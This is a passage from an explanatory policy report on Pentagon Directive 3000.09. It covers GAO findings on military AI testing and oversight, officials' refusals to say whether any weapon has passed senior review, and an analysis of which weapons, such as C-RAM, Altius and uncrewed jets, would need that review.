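None of this establishes that a program violated the directive. GAO examined related guidance, and it is unclear from its survey totals whether any of the four projects with unaligned requirements involved a weapon that the directive covers. The department also had not finished carrying out the implementation plan with which programs had to be consistent. As of April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of work were incomplete.

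GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed by email to both recommendations. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had made neither change by 22 October. Officials had already told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the AI office was reorganizing.

### Should testing be faster or more independent?

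Hegseth's case for less oversight is that slow testing also endangers troops. A soldier who waits three years for a better drone has to fight with a worse one in the meantime. In a November 2025 speech about purchasing, he said the department meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

The stronger case for speed comes from GAO, which also criticized the department's existing methods. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), published that December, it compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the practices of leading companies. Its staff reviewed policies and program documents, visited three military test organizations and interviewed officials. They looked for four practices:

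- involving testers early
- testing in repeated rounds
- using digital models of the product
- asking users for feedback throughout

GAO found some of these practices in the policies for software and urgent purchases, but few in the policies for major and middle-tier programs, which account for most weapons spending.

Repeated testing suits drones especially well. An enemy may change its jamming methods in weeks, so the results of a single large test at the end of development can be out of date by the time troops receive the weapon. Soldiers also notice problems that engineers miss, such as a warning light that is invisible in daylight.

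GAO made 13 recommendations. The department and the services agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Navy rejected the recommendation to require a formal process for continuing user feedback, and planned instead to recommend that program managers invite fleet representatives to join their test teams. All 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026, with some changes not due until January 2028. The review judged programs against four commercial practices, and a program could follow all four without ever testing a weapon against a realistic enemy. Like the later AI report, the review did not assess compliance with Directive 3000.09.

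The case for independent testing is that people who have spent years on a weapon want it to succeed, and so do the commanders waiting for it. An outside tester has less reason to choose easy conditions or explain away a bad result. According to POGO, Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after a series of embarrassing failures, including the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle in combat.

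Some defects are also too rare for a unit to find by trying a weapon out. Suppose the truck-hunting drone attacks the wrong vehicle once in every 100 flights. A unit that flew it 30 times would have about a 74 percent chance of seeing no such mistake. Testers would need roughly 300 flights without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100. If the military used 10,000 of these drones, an error rate of 1 in 100 could mean 100 attacks on the wrong vehicle.

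This calculation partly supports quick, repeated testing, since many units flying often would reach 300 flights sooner than a single formal test. But the flights can be added together only if the software and conditions stay much the same. A unit that updates its drones overnight, as Hegseth wants, may have to restart the count after each important change. Someone also has to record failures consistently and test under conditions that a unit would not create for itself, such as heavy jamming.

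The war in Ukraine gives an example of what weak testing can miss. Autonomous drones that American start-ups sent there were error-prone, hard to repair and easily defeated by fairly basic jamming, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. The drones failed in the field, not in a Pentagon test, and the institute does not date the failures, so they are not evidence about the drones the US military has bought since 2025. They do support the directive's requirement for tests against an enemy who takes countermeasures, because a trial with a basic jammer should have revealed the weakness before the drones went to war.

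The two approaches are compatible, and DOT&E's manual combines them. It requires testing to keep pace with an AI model's development and continue after fielding, while independent testers keep their own hidden data. For example, troops could fly each new version of a drone and log every failure, while an outside team checked the logs, ran tests on the hidden data and tried to jam or deceive the drone.

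That arrangement needs more testers because they would have to join a program early and stay with it. In its first three recommendations, GAO asks DOT&E and the under secretary for research and engineering to rewrite the testing policies to fit this approach, and the department planned to finish by the end of 2026. The cut to DOT&E therefore makes the faster kind of testing harder as well. Hegseth's memorandum would be easier to defend if the department had moved the lost positions into test teams that work alongside the drone programs.

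NSPM-11 adds to the testing workload by requiring rigorous testing of all AI that national security agencies adopt. The national security website War on the Rocks points out that the memorandum doesn't name an office responsible for this testing or direct any funding to it. DOT&E would be a natural choice for weapons, but its action officers already have more programs than they can properly oversee.

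## Which weapons are known to have passed through review or avoided it?

Searches in early December 2026 found no public source naming a US weapon that had passed the senior review, failed it or received a waiver. In 2019 and 2022, officials indicated that no weapon had gone through the review. Since January 2023, they have generally refused to discuss individual weapons. Outsiders can therefore judge whether a weapon seems to need the review, but not whether officials carried it out.

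### What officials said before 2023

In March 2019, Pentagon spokesperson Elissa Smith said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019). The reporter presented this as the answer to whether the waiver might already allow lethal AI in secret programs, so Smith seems to have meant that no such programs existed.

Her wording was narrower. If the Deputy Secretary had waived the review for a weapon, officials could still say that the weapon had not been "required" to undergo it. Four years later, Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) raised the possibility of such a waiver, as well as the simpler possibility that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review.

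The simpler explanation fits the other evidence better. Under the 2012 text, the same senior officials who would have conducted the review had to request a waiver together, so a program seeking a waiver would still have come to their attention. Demand for such weapons was also low. The reporter who quoted Smith wrote that every officer and official he had asked over at least eight years wanted AI to help people rather than replace them.

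Horowitz, who had just taken over the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, gave a similar answer three years after Smith. He confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022). Air Force Times' *Time is now to reconsider autonomous weapons rules, Horowitz says* (2022) dates his remarks to 17 May 2022. A request for a waiver would arguably have counted as triggering the process, but FedScoop paraphrased this part of his answer, so it can't settle whether he was also ruling out waiver requests.

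The review may have been working poorly even if nothing qualified for almost ten years. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the old directive required a review without explaining how to start one or whom to ask. In CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), the transcript of a January 2024 event, Horowitz said some people inside the department had thought the directive prohibited autonomous weapons. An office that believed this would never have submitted one, and even an office that understood the rules might have avoided the review, which Horowitz called "a huge bureaucratic lift". Confusion and the effort required may therefore have held back some weapons that no official had examined and rejected.

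Later accounts sometimes treated a lack of information about weapons development as evidence that there was none. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's primer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, stated that the United States was "not currently known to be developing" lethal autonomous weapons and that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. The national security website Lawfare summarized this as the United States not developing autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. That summary omits "known" and adds semi-autonomous weapons, which the US military has used for decades.

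The Congressional Research Service had dropped the sentence from its primer by March 2026. The primer now states that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing or has developed lethal autonomous weapons. It doesn't explain the change, which may just be routine editing. The older sentence can no longer be relied on as current, but its removal isn't evidence that a weapon has since passed the review.

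### Why did officials stop answering?

At a Pentagon briefing on 30 January 2023, civil society groups asked an official whether any weapon had undergone review under the 2012 version of the directive. He replied that he could not comment "on individual weapons systems", according to Human Rights Watch.

This did not really answer the question. The department could have said that the number was still zero without identifying a weapon, as Smith and Horowitz had both done. A weapon may have entered the process in the eight months since Horowitz's remark, or the department may have adopted a stricter rule about what to say.

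Such a rule would make some sense, because if officials said "none" when the number was zero and refused to comment otherwise, each refusal would reveal that a weapon was under review. But if officials always refuse, outsiders can learn almost nothing from a refusal.

DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, published in October 2023, reported that officials had repeatedly declined over several months to give any information about specific weapons. A Defense Department spokesperson wrote that September that the department was always evaluating which reviews its potential systems would need, but could not comment on the senior review of any particular weapon. When DefenseScoop asked whether silence was official policy, the spokesperson repeated the refusal without giving a reason.

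The directive makes the Defense Department's head of public affairs responsible for approving guidance on how to discuss autonomous weapons. The uniform answers may therefore follow a written rule, although DefenseScoop could describe only a "seemingly de facto standard".

An unnamed senior Pentagon expert on autonomy and AI went further at a defense technology conference in August 2023, telling DefenseScoop that "we have started that process". The expert was unsure how much more they could say because the matter was "not unclassified", but added that the department was putting the new version's rigor into practice.

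This remark is the best public evidence that the department had begun using the revised process, but it is ambiguous. It could mean that the under secretaries and the vice chairman were considering a particular weapon, or only that the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group had begun advising program offices on which weapons needed review. Horowitz told DefenseScoop that summer that "lots of conversations" were always going on about different systems, which fits the second possibility. The remark does not establish in either case that senior officials approved anything.

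Later accounts have added little. The Pentagon gave Bajak no answer either in November 2023. Two months later, Horowitz discussed the policy at length at CSIS but did not identify a reviewed weapon in the part devoted to the directive. In March 2026, after leaving the Pentagon, he told ChinaTalk that he found it hard to imagine a weapon run by a large language model surviving the department's review. This was an informed opinion about how strict the review would be, and he did not describe an actual case.

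The questions in GAO's October 2026 survey of military AI projects, as NPR described them, did not cover whether any project had needed or received senior approval.

### What does the public record show about particular weapons?

The table applies the directive to weapons in service or development, giving official descriptions more weight than sales claims. Little public information exists about how these weapons choose targets, and much of it is older than the current administration. "Apparently exempt" means that a weapon's public description fits an exemption, not that the Pentagon has published a decision to exempt it. No weapon in the table qualifies for the verdicts "confirmed reviewed" or "confirmed waived".

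| Weapon | What it is said to do | Who selects the target | Would it need senior review? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altius attack drone | Recognizes and tracks targets, and coordinates with other drones | An operator, according to its maker in 2023 | No, provided it has no autonomous mode | Apparently exempt, on the company's account |
| AI-powered drones sent to the Middle East in 2026 | Use AI for unspecified functions | Unclear | Only if they are armed, select their own targets and fit no exemption | Unknown |
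| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Uncrewed combat jets | Unclear | Yes, if the jets select their own targets to attack | Unknown |
| Sea Hunter and Overlord uncrewed ships | Navy vessels that were experimental in 2023 | No targeting role established | Not while unarmed or experimental | Unknown since 2023 |
| C-RAM base-defense gun | Automatically shoots down incoming fire | The system | No, if an operator can stop it | Apparently exempt |
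| Active protection systems on tanks | Intercept incoming missiles | The system | No, if an operator can stop them | Apparently exempt |

#### Defensive weapons

C-RAM is the clearest case of an autonomous weapon that is exempt from review. It is the Army's version of the Phalanx gun and automatically shoots down incoming missiles and rockets, according to Breaking Defense. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, also treated the gun as autonomous in 2023, when she cited ground-based Phalanx systems as an example of the department's decades of experience with autonomy in weapons. The exemption covers supervised guns that defend a staffed base, whether they fire at rockets or at drones.

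Some advocates of tighter rules would also exempt such defenses. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, except for time-critical defenses, for which five seconds could be too long.

Active protection systems, small missile defenses that fit on a tank, are harder to classify. The Army was starting to field them in 2019. A crew has very little time to veto the interception of a missile fired from nearby, though it can switch the system off beforehand or stop it from firing again. The directive requires an operator to be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so the exemption seems to depend on a single interception doing little harm to anything except the missile. Scharre cited these systems as an example of what the 2012 directive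 allowed without senior review, which supports the verdict in the table.

#### Uncrewed jets and ships

Breaking Defense listed the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft among programs that were still experimental in February 2023. If it has since entered formal development, whether it needed senior approval at that point depends on whether a person or the aircraft would choose the targets.

Whether an uncrewed jet needs both approvals depends on whether a person or the jet selects each target. If a pilot in another aircraft marks one enemy fighter and the uncrewed jet fires at it, the jet is a semi-autonomous weapon. If the pilot tells it to attack any enemy bomber in an area, it is autonomous and needs both approvals. The Air Force could also begin with the first method and add the second in a software update years later. Public sources do not show which methods the jets are meant to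 use, so a missing approval might be proper or a serious breach.

Sea Hunter and the Overlord ships were on the same list of experimental programs. The directive doesn't cover unarmed ships, even ones that can cross an ocean without a crew, so they need no senior review. Arming such a ship would bring it under the directive, but it would still need no review if a sailor ashore selected every target, or if its only weapon were a supervised gun to protect it from incoming missiles. It would need review if it could find and attack enemy vessels that nobody had selected. The Navy's intentions for these ships in 2026 are unclear from the available record, and the 2023 description is too old to justify calling them "apparently exempt".

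#### Attack drones

The conclusion about Altius is based on a 2023 statement by Anduril's chief executive about the operator's role. The statement is relevant, but it is weaker evidence than an official description, because the company can explain how it designed the drone but the armed services decide how to use it. An update since 2023 could also have added an autonomous mode.

The nearly 10,000 AI-powered drones that the Army reportedly sent to the Middle East are the most recent deployment in the table, but their AI may only help them navigate. Hicks made a similar distinction when she said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons.

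If the drones select their own targets for offensive attacks, the Army would have needed either senior approval before fielding them or a waiver. Nothing in the public account suggests that it sent them without either. An official statement about who selects the targets would resolve most of the uncertainty. It would matter more here than for an experimental ship because troops may already be using the drones.

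### Has anyone alleged that a weapon bypassed the review?

A narrow search in early December 2026 found no specific allegation that the Pentagon had fielded a named weapon without a required senior review, but the search may have missed one.

The criticisms that turned up concern the policy or its future. After the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's restrictions in February 2026, Human Rights Watch wrote that the department was "unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards" on the development of weapons. A dispute over a contract for AI models prompted that prediction. In a June 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) described the existing directive as guiding "rigorous procedures" and worried about losing them.

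Human Rights Watch noted in 2023 that critics believed early armed drones had escaped proper review because the military first deployed them for surveillance, without weapons. It did not identify the drones or claim that they chose their own targets, so this does not establish that they needed the directive's senior review. But officials might plausibly avoid that review in a similar way, by treating an armed version as a small change to an aircraft they already own. To prevent this, the 2023 text expressly covers modifications that turn an existing weapon into an autonomous one.

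The most detailed dispute about a named US program concerned ATLAS, the Army's Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System. In early 2019, the Army publicly asked companies for ideas on technology that would let ground vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster than the existing manual process. Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at Berkeley who campaigns for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense that this was essentially the United Nations' definition of lethal autonomy.

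The Army replied that a human would always make the final decision to fire. It added a paragraph to the notice promising to follow the department's legal and ethical standards, but did not change the program. By the Army's account, the software would have helped a soldier find and aim at a target, so the weapon would have been semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review. Even if Russell's reading was right, the Army had not bypassed that review, because a request for ideas comes well before formal development.

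Russell was not fully reassured. He argued that outsiders might reasonably judge a program by what it could become, especially since a former deputy secretary had said he wanted adversaries to wonder what was "behind the black curtain". His argument is a good reason to want more evidence than an official's promise, but it does not show that the Army broke its rules.

The episode also showed that one part of the Pentagon may know little about another's work. The Army apparently had not told the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center about ATLAS. The center found out when someone outside its staff saw the announcement on a contracting website and alerted it. The working group created in 2023 does not fully solve this problem, because a project could still go unnoticed if its managers see no need to consult the group.

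### What could explain the missing record?

A weapon might have no public record of senior review for at least five reasons, and the government would hold different internal documents in each case.

| Explanation | What records should exist | Who could check them |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is exempt | A written decision before formal development and again before fielding | Purchasing officials and internal auditors |
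| It is still in early research | No record of senior review | Officials who know what stage the program has reached |
| Officials approved it in secret | A request to the Pentagon's policy office and the resulting approval | Cleared officials, and Congress through its yearly report |
| The Deputy Secretary waived the review | The waiver and, under the newest reporting law, a notice to Congress | The defense committees |
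| Someone classified it wrongly | A mistaken exemption decision, or none | Anyone with access to both the program's files and the weapon's design |

Guns like C-RAM and missiles whose operators choose the target were most likely exempt from review. The directive calls for the Department of Defense to record exemption decisions at two points, regardless of how it buys the weapon. An inspector general could therefore compare a sample of these records with how the weapons work. This would be a better test than asking a spokesperson, who may know only what the program office has reported.

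Early research probably explains why many projects had not gone through review in 2023. Late that year the department had more than 800 unclassified AI projects, many of them still in testing, according to Bajak. He described LongShot, an uncrewed aircraft that General Atomics was developing with the Pentagon's research agency to work alongside piloted jets. The Army conducted a live-fire exercise with an experimental robotic vehicle in 2021, but that doesn't prove the vehicle had left the research stage, since exercises do not count as fielding under the directive.

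The directive binds only the department, so a company can also build and demonstrate an autonomous weapon with its own money. A sales video of a drone hunting trucks by itself is not evidence that the drone bypassed review. The video becomes relevant if the department takes the drone into formal development or gives it to troops for operations. Sales to other countries go through a different approval process, so a foreign army's use of an American weapon doesn't show that the US military has approved it for its own forces.

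The research explanation weakens with time. Bajak found little dispute in 2023 among scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. If that forecast was right, some weapons should by now have reached the stage that requires approval. The forecast may have been too optimistic, or the services may have kept an operator in charge of selecting targets. Either way, the statements from 2019 and 2022 are increasingly poor evidence of what the Pentagon has approved as of December 2026.

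The August 2023 remark to DefenseScoop is consistent with secret approval, and an approval is fairly easy to keep secret. The directive requires program offices to send their requests to one policy office, but it doesn't require anyone to announce the result. A classified review could still be rigorous, because the officials involved would see the test results and legal advice, but the public couldn't tell whether it had taken place.

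A waiver should be easier to trace now than in 2019, because the law summarized by AGORA requires the Pentagon to notify Congress. But the Pentagon can still lawfully grant a waiver and report it to Congress without the public learning of it.

Wrong classification is the hardest explanation to rule out because it can happen without anyone involved noticing. An office might believe that its drone is semi-autonomous because an operator chooses the search area, even though the drone picks the vehicle. In July 2026, Just Security was still reporting disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon, so honest mistakes are plausible. In 2023, Human Rights Watch asked for greater clarity about which person or agency decides whether a weapon needs the review.

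The missing record alone does not show which explanation is correct, but their likelihood varies by weapon. If an official description established that a fielded drone searched for and attacked vehicles nobody had selected, exemption and early research would no longer explain the missing record. The remaining explanations would be secret approval, a waiver or a mistake, and it would be reasonable to ask the department which applied. The public descriptions of the jets, ships and drones in the table are not detailed enough to narrow the explanations in this way.
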